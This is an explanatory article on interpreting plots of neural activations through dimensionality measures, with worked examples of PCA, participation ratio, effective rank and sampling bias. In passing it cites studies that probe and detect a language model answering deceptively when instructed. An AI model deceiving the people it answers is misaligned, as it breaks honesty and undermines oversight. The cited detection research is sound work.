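# Using dimensionality estimates to interpret two- and three-dimensional plots of neural activations

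## Activations, projections and what a cluster claim asserts

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers. To study what a network represents, researchers record these lists, called activations, for many inputs and plot them. Each input becomes a dot in two or three dimensions, coloured by some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or false. When the colours fall into separate patches, researchers often present the plot as evidence about the network.

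An activation vector can contain several thousand numbers, so nearly every two- or three-dimensional plot of activations leaves something out. Dimensionality estimates give a rough idea of how much. Two common ones, the effective rank and the participation ratio, summarize the spread of the data as a single number, roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary appreciably. These estimates are much less useful for deciding whether the clusters in a plot are real groups, as a very small example can show.

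### From a network to a matrix

Most current work of this kind studies transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this "residual stream" as a shared channel in which each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. A token's vector after a given layer is its activation at that layer. The vector's length d, the model's hidden size, is typically in the thousands. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many interpretability papers, d is 4,096.

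A text has many tokens, so a researcher who wants one vector per input has to pick one token or average over several. *Representations in Motion* (2026) plots the activation of a single token at each of Llama's 32 layers. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), which also uses Llama, takes only layer 15 and averages over all the tokens of the assistant's reply. With either method, n inputs give n vectors at any one layer. Stacking them as rows gives a matrix X with n rows and d columns, where d is the length of each vector. For a thousand statements run through Llama, X has about four million entries.

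Plotting one column against another would rarely help. As Barez and colleagues point out, no operation in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates, so the model may represent something along any direction, as a combination of many columns. The researcher therefore has to look for good directions before plotting.

### Principal components, worked by hand

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most. An example with four inputs and a model with only two coordinates is enough to show every step.

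| Input | Activation | After centring | Position on 1st component | Position on 2nd component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 5) | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| B | (6, 7) | (1, 3) | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| C | (2, 3) | (−3, −1) | −2.83 | −1.41 |
| D | (4, 1) | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | 1.41 |

Centring comes first. The average activation is (5, 4), and subtracting it from every row moves the middle of the cloud to the origin, so that what remains is variation between inputs. The covariance matrix then records how the coordinates vary, alone and together. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the two coordinates, here (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5 for each. The off-diagonal entry is the average product of the two coordinates, (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3, and it is positive because inputs that score high on one coordinate tend to score high on the other. In general, for centred X, the covariance matrix is XᵀX/n, with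 d rows and d columns. (Many programs divide by n − 1 instead. That rescales every variance by the same factor and leaves their proportions alone.)

An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretch factor, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along that direction. The example has two eigenvectors, the rising diagonal with eigenvalue 8 and the falling diagonal with eigenvalue 2, which are the first and second principal components. The list of eigenvalues, largest first, is the covariance spectrum. The first component has a variance share of 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. Real activations have d principal components, and a two-dimensional PCA plot keeps only the two with the largest eigenvalues.

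Now suppose the plot showed only one component. A and B would land on the same spot, and so would C and D, although A and B are 2.83 units apart in the full data. If A and D were true statements and B and C were false, the plot would mix the two labels completely, and the whole difference between them would lie in the discarded 20%. PCA can discard this difference because it ranks directions by variance, without using labels.

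The spectrum cannot show whether gaps separate groups of points. Ten thousand points in one smooth oval cloud, with variances of 8 and 2 along the same two diagonals, have the same covariance matrix as the four isolated points. Every number computed from the eigenvalues, including the effective rank and the participation ratio, is therefore also the same.

In real data, the share of variance on the plane varies widely. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of such methods, plots 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a vector of 768 numbers. The first two components held 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA plot was a blur. The review also plots gene-activity measurements from 23,800 mouse brain cells, which had already been reduced to 50 components. The first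 two held 49.1% of the variance, and the plot showed three major classes of cell.

t-SNE and UMAP, the other two methods that readers will meet constantly, have a different aim. They try to place the points on the plane so that each one's near neighbours in the full space are still its neighbours in the picture, and they give up on preserving distances in general. The axes of the result have no meaning of their own, and a different starting arrangement can lead to a different picture. On the Wikipedia paragraphs both methods produced numerous compact islands that matched topics such as video games or mathematics, where PCA had shown fog. Whether islands like these exist in the full space is a separate matter, which the picture alone cannot settle.

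### Two meanings of "dimension"

The word "dimensionality" covers at least two quantities, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) illustrates the difference by having the reader print the article on a sheet of paper and fold it into an origami crane. The sheet is still a two-dimensional surface, since two coordinates locate any letter on it, but the crane takes up three dimensions of space. PCA would find the crane's three dimensions, but it would not help anyone read the text, which requires unfolding the paper.

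The embedding dimension of a dataset is the number of linear directions the data occupy (three for the crane). The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the data lie (two). Papers on t-SNE and UMAP use "embedding" differently, to mean the finished picture. The embedding dimension can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, give the example of a ring, where one angle locates every point but a flat ring needs two linear dimensions and a warped one needs three or more. They also note that the embedding dimension of real data depends on the chosen cut-off. Researchers commonly count the components that together reach 80% of the variance.

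Perich's main example comes from grid cells, neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex that fire in a regular pattern of places as the animal moves. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues took the firing rates of 149 such cells, kept the first six principal components and used UMAP to draw the result in three dimensions, where it looked like a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The activity therefore has 149 dimensions if one counts cells, about six if one counts linear directions, and two if one counts the coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface. Perich regards all three answers as valid.

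Gardner and colleagues judged that the UMAP picture did not lend itself to measuring the shape, so they went back to the six-dimensional data and ran a separate test that detects holes in a cloud of points, an approach worth copying. In all six groups of grid cells they examined, the test detected the holes a torus should have, and these persisted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

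Language models offer a close parallel. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line of text. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, but the points formed a single twisting curve, and one number, the count, determines the position along it.

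The effective rank and the participation ratio measure linear dimension, so a value near six for data like these is compatible with one or two variables generating them. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't guarantee that a flat plot will be faithful. A torus is a two-dimensional surface, but flattening it onto a plane requires cutting it or making parts of it overlap.

### Three claims behind one picture

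Suppose a plot of activations shows true statements as a blue patch and false statements as a red one. An author might use it to support any of three claims. The first is class separation, which means that an activation's label can be predicted from the activation. The second is that the activations form clusters. The third is that the model uses the distinction, so its answers would change if the difference between true and false statements were removed from its activations. Authors easily move from one claim to the next in their captions, and readers expect them to. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) observes that people look at a plot of handwritten digits and expect ten well-separated groups, one for each digit.

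Clusters are usually defined as regions where points are dense, with sparser regions between them. This definition goes back to the statistician John Hartigan, whom *Moving Up the Cluster Tree with the Gradient Flow* (2021) quotes. More precisely, the clusters at a given density level are the connected pieces of the region where the density is above that level. The number of clusters can change with the level. For example, a density curve with a tall peak and a lower one has two clusters at a level between the valley and the top of the lower peak, but only one above that.

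The density definition is one of several. Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that the right definition depends on what the clusters are for. The k-means algorithm, for instance, divides the data into as many compact groups as the user asks for, whether or not there are sparse regions between them. But someone who points out two patches in a plot is claiming that there is a gap between them, and the density definition requires one. It also doesn't depend on labels, so colouring the points doesn't change whether a cluster exists.

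Classes can therefore be easy to tell apart even where no clusters exist. If points are spread evenly over a square, with the left half coloured blue and the right half red, a vertical line separates the colours perfectly, although the density is the same everywhere. The same can happen with two bell-shaped groups of equal size and spread on a line. If their averages are two standard deviations apart, the combined density has only one peak, yet a simple threshold still assigns about 84% of the points to the correct group.

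Real data can also predict a label well without forming separate clusters. Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019), in *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, drew 400 records from a public dataset of men's and women's heights and weights. Guessing sex from the two measurements would be far more accurate than chance, but a density-based clustering algorithm put all but two of the records in a single cluster. The same is probably true of the activations that represent character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If tokens are labelled by whether they fall in the first or second half of a 150-character line, a classifier should get nearly all of them right except close to the middle, even though the average activations lie along one continuous curve.

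Data can also contain real clusters that do not match the class labels. In wrist-sensor recordings of people on stairs, Zhang and colleagues found that the "descending" class split into two dense regions, one of which overlapped with "climbing". Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Classes are not Clusters*, warn against assuming that classes and clusters match, since one class can split into several clusters and several classes can merge into one.

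The claim that the model uses a property is of a different kind, because no arrangement of points can establish it. Barez and colleagues make this distinction for probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from the activations. A successful probe is evidence that the activations encode the property, but not that the model relies on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the difference in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when it was instructed to answer deceptively. They split its activations into many component features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered both to a truth probe and to the model's answer flipped up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing an equally large set that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

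A model can also use a distinction that doesn't form clusters. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the directions that carry the character count, Claude's predictions got much worse where a line break was due but barely worse elsewhere. So Claude uses the count, which it represents as a smooth curve with no groups.

A reader looking at a coloured plot, perhaps with a participation ratio or an effective rank printed beside it, has to work out which of these claims the plot and the number support, and what further evidence the others would need. The number is calculated from variances alone. It helps show how much of the data the plot leaves out, but claims about clusters, or about what the model does with them, need additional evidence.

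## Computing the effective rank and the participation ratio

Both measures start from the variance shares of the principal components, written here as p₁, p₂ and so on. In the four-input example above, with eigenvalues of 8 and 2, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The data vary in two directions, but much more in one than in the other, so a sensible count should fall between one and two. The participation ratio is 1.47 and the effective rank is 1.65.

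Del Giudice (2020) defines effective dimensionality as the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance along each, so the effective rank and the participation ratio are not literal counts of dimensions. The definition doesn't specify what makes two spectra equivalent, and the two measures use different criteria. Their values are similar in the small example, but they can differ by more than a factor of ten on a spectrum with a long tail of small eigenvalues.

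### The participation ratio

The participation ratio (PR) is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

For eigenvalues of 8 and 2, the PR is 100/68. The PR is also the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares of variance. If the total variance were cut into many equal units, each belonging to one component, that sum would be the probability that two units drawn at random came from the same component. With r equal components, this probability is 1/r, so the PR is r. If one of the r eigenvalues then shrinks, the PR falls gradually from r towards r − 1, whereas the ordinary rank stays at r until that eigenvalue reaches zero. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls the PR "softer" than the rank for this reason.

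The participation ratio (PR) comes from physics, where it describes how many atoms take part in a vibration. Later users usually trace it to *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica* (1970), in which Bell and Dean computed the vibrations of silica glass and found them generally less extended in space than those of a perfect crystal. There, the shares belong to atoms rather than to principal components. Some physicists also divide by the number of particles, as in *Structural, mechanical, and vibrational properties of particulate physical gels* (2021), so the ratio gives the fraction of particles taking part and never exceeds 1. A published PR below 1 has therefore probably been normalised.

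Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, computed the PR from the covariance spectrum of motor cortex neurons in two monkeys reaching for targets. One monkey's 109 recorded neurons had a PR of 7.1, and the other's 42 had a PR of 4.6. They chose the PR largely because it makes the algebra easy. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, and the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries, so the PR can be computed without finding the eigenvalues. The matrix in the four-input example has two 5s on the diagonal and two 3s off it, so its PR is (5 + 5)²/(25 + 25 + 9 + 9), or 100/68, as before.

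Gao and colleagues also point out that the matrix of similarities between inputs has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor. For a thousand statements run through Llama, a researcher can therefore compute the same PR from the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix XXᵀ instead of the 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix.

In language models, the PR can change a lot between layers. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer transformers with 768 coordinates per activation. In the models that trained successfully, the PR dropped to roughly ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more at the last layer.

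### The effective rank

The effective rank dates from 2007, when Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, took up a problem in signal processing. Engineers sometimes need to find the parameter values at which a matrix loses rank, but rank jumps between whole numbers, so an optimiser that works by small improvements has nothing to follow. They wanted a version of the rank that changes smoothly, and built it from the Shannon entropy of the normalised spectrum:

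H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), effective rank = exp(H)

Entropy measures how evenly the shares spread. It is zero when one component has all the variance and ln r when r components have equal amounts, so taking the exponential turns it back into a number of components. Shares of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.50, and exp(0.50) is 1.65. (Code that computes the entropy with base-2 logarithms has to raise 2 to that power, not e. If an effective rank comes out larger than the rank, this mistake is a likely cause.)

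Roy and Vetterli illustrate effective rank with a four-by-four matrix whose entries depend on a correlation ρ. The matrix has rank 4 at both ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.9, but its effective rank falls from 4 to 1.49.

They also connect the measure to a result that L. L. Campbell published in 1960. If R independent random vectors each have M coordinates, and we multiply their coordinates together in every combination, describing the product exactly takes M^R coefficients. Campbell showed that a smaller number K is enough to make the relative error vanish as R grows, and that the R-th root of K approaches exp(H). The effective rank is therefore the average number of coefficients needed per vector, but only for long products. The same number of components may not describe a single activation well.

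Roy and Vetterli define the effective rank of any matrix using its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, which are variances. Those of the centred data matrix X are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, which are standard deviations. Researchers can correctly apply the definition to either matrix, but they will get different answers for the same activations. Campbell's result is a reason to use the eigenvalues, because its shares are shares of variance. Below, "effective rank" and "PR" refer to values computed from the eigenvalues unless the text says otherwise.

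### One family of measures

Ecologists face the same problem when they ask how many species a forest effectively has, given that a few are common and many are rare. Their answer is a family of measures called Hill numbers, which *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) describes as exponentials of the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon's. For an order q other than 1, the Hill number is

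D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

As q approaches 1, the formula approaches exp(H), the effective rank. Setting q to 2 gives the PR. At q = 0, every non-zero share counts as 1, so the result is the ordinary rank. As q grows without limit, only the largest share matters and the result approaches 1/p₁, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. Many authors call this ratio the stable rank.

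For any spectrum, the rank is the largest of the four measures, followed by the effective rank, the PR and the stable rank. They are equal only when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. This order holds because each measure is 1 divided by an average of the components' shares of the total variance, with each component weighted by its own variance. The rank uses the harmonic mean, the effective rank the geometric mean, the PR the arithmetic mean, and the stable rank the maximum. These averages increase in that order, so their reciprocals decrease.

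### Two spectra worked by hand

Suppose four components have variance shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The squares add up to 0.344, so the PR is 2.91. Because each share is a power of one half, the entropy simplifies to (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3) × ln 2, or 1.75 ln 2. The effective rank is therefore 2 to the power 1.75, which is 3.36. The stable rank is 1/0.5, or 2.

Now suppose one component has half the variance and 1,000 others have 0.05% each. The largest share is the same as before, but almost everything else changes.

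| Measure | Shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | Share 0.5 and 1,000 shares of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 1,001 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 3.83 | 928 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 3.36 | 63.2 |
| PR from eigenvalues | 2.91 | 4.00 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 2 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 4 | 801 |

In the second spectrum, one component accounts for half the variance, and 1,000 components with shares of 0.0005 each account for the other half. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 0.0005 is about 0.25, so the PR, which is its reciprocal, is about 4. Making the smaller share a hundred times smaller would barely change this mean. The geometric mean is about 0.016, which gives an effective rank of 63. With m small components instead of 1,000, the PR is 4m/(m + 1) and the effective rank is 2√m, so 10,000 small components would raise the effective rank to 200 but leave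 the PR at about 4. The PR cannot exceed 1/p₁², where p₁ is the largest share, however many small components there are.

Computing the effective rank from singular values rather than variances gives the small components much more weight. The first component has 1,000 times the variance of any other, but only about 32 times the standard deviation. After normalisation, its share falls from 50% to 3% and the thousand small components have the other 97%, so the effective rank jumps to 928.

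Gao and colleagues found that, for several typical spectra, keeping about as many components as the PR captures between 80% and 90% of the variance. The first spectrum fits this pattern, with a PR close to 3 and 87.5% of the variance in three components. The second is an exception, since four components capture only 50.2%.

Their rule holds where eigenvalues fall off quickly. In a long spectrum that decays exponentially, the effective rank is about 1.36 times the PR, and the number of components needed for 90% of the variance is about 1.15 times the PR. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) argues more generally that the PR and the effective rank of smoothly decaying spectra differ only by a constant factor, and concludes that the two measures characterise the data similarly.

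But the factor depends on the shape of the decay and is not always small. *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality* (Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the PR when the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k raised to a negative power. If that power is −1.5 and the spectrum goes on indefinitely, the PR is 5.7, the effective rank is about 25, and it takes 59 components to reach 90% of the variance. The PR gives little idea of how much variance lies outside the first few components, even though this spectrum has no sudden drop followed by a flat tail.

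In real data, the participation ratio (PR) can be much smaller than the number of principal components needed to explain most of the variance. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 language models for metaphors on twelve topics and used an embedding model to turn each response into a vector. The PR of the pooled responses averaged 13.8 across topics, but explaining 90% of the variance took 60 to 110 components, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

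### What one number leaves out

Very different spectra can have the same PR. A spectrum with four equal nonzero components has a PR of 4, and the second worked spectrum has a PR of 4.00. A two-dimensional plot of the four-component spectrum can show half the variance, and two more components account for the rest. In the second worked spectrum, the variance left out of such a plot is spread over hundreds of directions.

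This makes fixed ranges for interpreting the PR risky. Mechanistic Validity's *E08 — Participation Ratio*, an online guide to interpretability measures, treats a PR between 1 and 3 as a sign that an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) performs a nearly one-dimensional operation. Suppose a head's output has 64 coordinates, with 60% of its variance on one component and the rest spread evenly over the other 63. Its PR is 2.8, which is within that range, but its effective rank is about 10. The PR cannot show whether the other 40% of the variance matters to the model, because that depends on the head's function.

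These measures also don't depend on overall scale. Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies every eigenvalue by a hundred but leaves each one's share of the total unchanged. Schaeffer and colleagues saw the effect of this in metaphors about time. Within each model, responses on this topic were closer together than responses on any of the other eleven. Yet time was one of the two most diverse topics by effective rank and PR, because the small differences between responses pointed in many directions. The total variance is also needed to tell how tightly the points cluster.

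### The same name for different quantities

The term "effective rank" has no settled meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues compute it from eigenvalues, citing Roy and Vetterli. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (Thépaut and Verzelen, 2021) lists several "effective ranks", including the Shannon version from singular values and the ratio of the total variance to the largest eigenvalue. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses the term for the participation ratio. Other authors use it for a cutoff count, the number of components that together reach 90% or another chosen share. Depending on the paper, the "effective rank" of the second worked spectrum could be 2, 4, 63, 801 or 928.

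The reverse also happens. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) uses the exponential of the eigenvalue entropy but calls it the "effective dimension". The term "participation ratio" can also be ambiguous. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, put singular values into the PR formula when they analyse a regression matrix. Using the singular values of the data matrix for the second spectrum would give 532 instead of 4. Reliably comparing numbers from two papers requires checking the formula in each and whether its λ's or σ's are variances or standard deviations.

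### Local estimates answer a different question

All the measures so far describe linear spread across the whole dataset. Intrinsic dimension estimators instead use small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat.

TwoNN, a method that Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017, uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, a point's nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the region closer than its second-nearest. The chance that it is less than half as far away as the second-nearest is therefore (1/2)^d, which is one in two on a line, one in four on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller averages 1/d, so TwoNN averages this logarithm over all the points and takes the reciprocal to estimate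 d.

TwoNN assumes that points are randomly scattered, so it suits individual activations better than evenly spaced averages. If the averages along Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve lie at nearly regular intervals, for example, each one has a neighbour on either side at almost the same distance. The ratio of these distances is then close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and TwoNN would report a very high dimension for a one-dimensional curve.

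The scale-dependent PR of Recanatesi and colleagues has an explicit neighbourhood size, the radius r. For each point, they compute the PR from the covariance matrix of all the data within r, then average over many points. Their clearest test is a spiral drawn on a plane with some noise added. At the smallest radii, the noise spreads the points in both directions, so the data look two-dimensional. At intermediate radii, each neighbourhood is a short piece of curve, and the dimension is close to one. When the radius covers the whole spiral, the dimension returns to two, which is the ordinary PR of the full dataset. The dimension of the data depends on scale, which a curve of PR against radius shows better than a single number.

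At small radii, the scale-dependent PR agrees with the correlation dimension, an older estimate based on how fast the number of pairs of points closer than r grows with r. The correlation dimension needs a lot of data. With 50,000 points from a ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud, Recanatesi and colleagues could not find a range of radii over which the correlation dimension was stable, while the scale-dependent PR stayed constant.

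Local estimates are no better than global ones at establishing clusters. Once two groups are far enough apart that every point's two nearest neighbours belong to its own group, moving them further apart changes the global PR but not the TwoNN estimate. Two equal round groups with unit variance in each of 100 dimensions have a PR of 100 when their centres coincide and 3.9 when the centres are 20 units apart. But a single elongated cloud with the same variances as the separated groups also has a PR of 3.9.

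### Choosing and reporting a measure

The choice between the effective rank and the PR depends on whether overestimating or underestimating the number of dimensions would do more harm. *BenchScope* (2026), which estimates how many independent abilities a set of AI benchmarks measures, prefers the PR because it is more sensitive to dominant components. The lower estimate is the cautious one there, because overstating the number of dimensions would make the benchmark suite look broader than it is. For someone judging a two-dimensional plot, the higher estimate is the cautious one. A low PR suggests that the plot leaves out little, but the variance that the PR discounts is mostly variance that the plot leaves out.

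For plots, the sensible default is to compute both the PR and the effective rank from the eigenvalues of the centred covariance matrix. If the effective rank is well above 1.4 times the PR, the spectrum has a heavier tail than exponential decay would produce, and the reader should see the spectrum. A cutoff count is the right number to use when deciding how many components to keep before further analysis, although Recanatesi and colleagues rightly object that the threshold is arbitrary. A claim about a curve or surface requires a local estimate of dimensionality, preferably at several scales.

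The choice of measure may matter less for comparisons than for absolute values. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared six wordings of their prompt, the PR and the effective rank of the pooled responses put the wordings in nearly the same order. A claim that one layer or prompt produces more varied activations than another is better supported if both measures give the same ordering.

A report should name the formula, state whether it uses eigenvalues or singular values, and give the number of inputs, because small samples bias the estimate. It should also give the variance share of each plotted component. For the second worked spectrum, a caption could read: "PR 4.0, effective rank 63 (both from covariance eigenvalues; 5,000 inputs, 4,096 coordinates); first component 50% of variance, second 0.05%; 801 components for 90%."

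## How sampling and preprocessing change the estimate

The PR and the effective rank describe a matrix of activations, which depends on how many inputs the analyst runs, which tokens they keep, and how they handle extreme values. Some of these choices can change the PR a hundredfold for the same model.

### Small samples lower the PR

The similarity matrix XXᵀ, which gives the same PR as the covariance matrix, makes it easy to see what goes wrong with too few inputs. Suppose the activations come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and total variance T. The PR is the squared sum of the matrix's diagonal entries divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one activation, which is close to T when the true PR is large, so the n diagonal entries add up to about nT. The other entries, roughly n² of them, are dot products between different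 inputs, and their squares average T²/PR(true). This gives

1/PR(measured) ≈ (nT² + n²T²/PR(true)) / (nT)² = 1/PR(true) + 1/n

The 1/n term comes entirely from the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself. In a small sample, these self-comparisons make up a large part of the total, so the inputs look more alike than they are.

| True PR | Measured with 48 inputs | With 200 | With 483 | With 5,000 |
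|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| 100 | 32 | 67 | 83 | 98 |
| 500 | 44 | 143 | 246 | 455 |

Getting within 10% of the true PR takes about nine times as many inputs as the true PR. An analyst can also solve the formula for the true PR, n × PR(measured) / (n − PR(measured)), where n is the number of inputs, but the result becomes unstable as the measured PR approaches n. With 48 inputs, a measured PR of 40 implies a true PR of 240, and a measured PR of 42 implies 336.

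The bias also shrinks differences between estimates. In the table, true values that differ by a factor of 25 give estimates that differ by only a factor of three with 48 inputs. The estimates stay in the same order as the true values if n is the same for both, but the order can reverse if n differs. For example, a true PR of 100 measured with 483 inputs gives a higher estimate than a true PR of 500 measured with 48. Someone comparing 400 true statements with 60 false ones should therefore subsample the true statements to 60 first.

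In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) used the activation at the last prompt token for 200 questions in each combination of three language models and three benchmarks. Vera notes that the covariance matrix of 200 centred activations can have at most 199 non-zero eigenvalues. When Vera recomputed the participation ratio (PR) with subsets of 25 to 150 questions, the main differences between prompting methods remained. This supports the comparisons, but the absolute values could still be well below the true ones.

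Ten inputs may be too few even to rank models by PR. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight models using 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts. The ranking from 10 prompts was unrelated to the one from 1,000 (a rank correlation of 0.05), while the ranking from 100 matched it almost perfectly (at least 0.98). Some absolute values kept drifting. The paper divides the PR by the number of token activations or the hidden size, whichever is smaller, so a change in the divisor can also change its figures. With 100 samples from each of three text collections, a model's PR could also differ by up to a factor of three depending on the collection.

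A small sample can lower the effective rank far more than the PR, because the effective rank gives more weight to the many small components that the sample misses. For example, the spectrum from the previous section has one share of 0.5 and 1,000 shares of 0.0005. With 100 inputs, its PR drops only from 4.0 to about 3.8, but its effective rank drops from 63 to about 19. Even with 1,000 inputs, the effective rank is only about 49.

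Averaging estimates from many small samples doesn't remove the bias, since each estimate has the same bias. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes the effective rank separately for each batch of tokens and reports the mean over batches, so the bias depends on the number of tokens in a batch, however large the whole dataset is. By contrast, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses 10 million activations of each type and checks that this is enough for a stable spectrum.

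### Leaving out the self-comparisons

Chanwoo Chun and colleagues, in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, remove the 1/n term by never pairing an input with itself. If the mean is known to be zero, the corrected PR is the average product of squared lengths over all pairs of different inputs, divided by the average squared dot product over the same pairs. In practice the mean has to be estimated from the data, so every centred activation depends on every input. The full formula therefore averages over sets of up to four different inputs and needs at least four. Its numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio keeps a small bias.

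The correction for sampling has separate versions for rows (inputs) and columns (coordinates, such as neurons). A neuroscientist records only some of the neurons in a brain region, so both the inputs and the coordinates are samples, and the estimate needs both corrections. Someone studying a language model has all the coordinates and needs only the row correction.

Chun and colleagues tested the corrected estimate on synthetic data with a known PR. Each entry of the data matrix was the dot product of two random 50-coordinate vectors, one for the input and one for the neuron, plus a little noise (variance 0.2). As such a matrix grows, its noise-free PR approaches 50. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the uncorrected PR should be about 25, because sampling the inputs and sampling the neurons each add 1/100 to 1/PR. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of matrix sizes,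 with a slight bias when there were very few inputs or neurons.

The true dimensionality of a real model's activations is unknown, so the test was whether the estimate stays the same as the sample shrinks. The test used 483 sentences in each of nine languages, and the participation ratio (PR) was computed separately for each language from Llama 3's 4,096-coordinate activations at the last token of each sentence. In the last layer, the corrected estimate was nearly the same for small subsets as for the full set, while the ordinary PR depended heavily on the number of sentences. Correcting only the columns made almost no difference, as expected.

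They then computed the PR at every layer from just 48 sentences. The ordinary PR was much too low, but it preserved the overall shape of the profile, a rise towards the middle layers followed by a fall. It hid finer variation between layers. Both results follow from the formula. Because n was the same at every layer, the layers stayed in the same order, but the differences among high-dimensional layers shrank most.

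The simple 1/n formula assumes that activations have similar lengths. When lengths vary a lot, the longest activations dominate the diagonal and the bias gets worse. Chun and colleagues derive a more general formula that in effect replaces n with a smaller number, which is n times the square of the mean squared length, divided by the mean fourth power of the length. If one activation in a hundred has 100 times the squared length of the others, 1,000 activations count as only about 39.

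Local estimates have the same problem, because a small neighbourhood contains few points. In noisy simulated data, Chun and colleagues found that the ordinary local PR was too low and TwoNN was much too high. The corrected local PR approached the true dimension as the radius shrank.

### When one coordinate dominates

More data won't help if a single coordinate has most of the variance. Suppose it has 95%, and the other coordinates, which share the remaining 5%, have a PR of 200 on their own. If the two parts are uncorrelated, the PR of the whole is 1/(0.95² + 0.05²/200), or about 1.1. The effective rank is about 1.6 if the remaining variance is split equally among 200 components. A two-dimensional PCA plot of these data would show slightly more than 95% of the variance, nearly all of it from the one coordinate.

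Language models routinely produce such coordinates. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) describes them as a few fixed coordinates whose values can be thousands of times the median, mostly at the first token of the input. These large values appear within the first few layers and then stay almost constant.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) counted how many principal components were needed to explain set shares of the variance, from 50% to 95%, in each layer of a range of models. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count collapsed in the middle layers, where one or two components could be enough, and rose again only at the very end. Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2 compressed their activations gradually and could need hundreds of components. The collapse coincided with extreme activation values, which reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B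 but only 30 to 40 in Llama. The activations still carried grammatical information despite the collapse, since linear probes for features such as tense and number kept an accuracy of around 90% or more in English throughout the layers.

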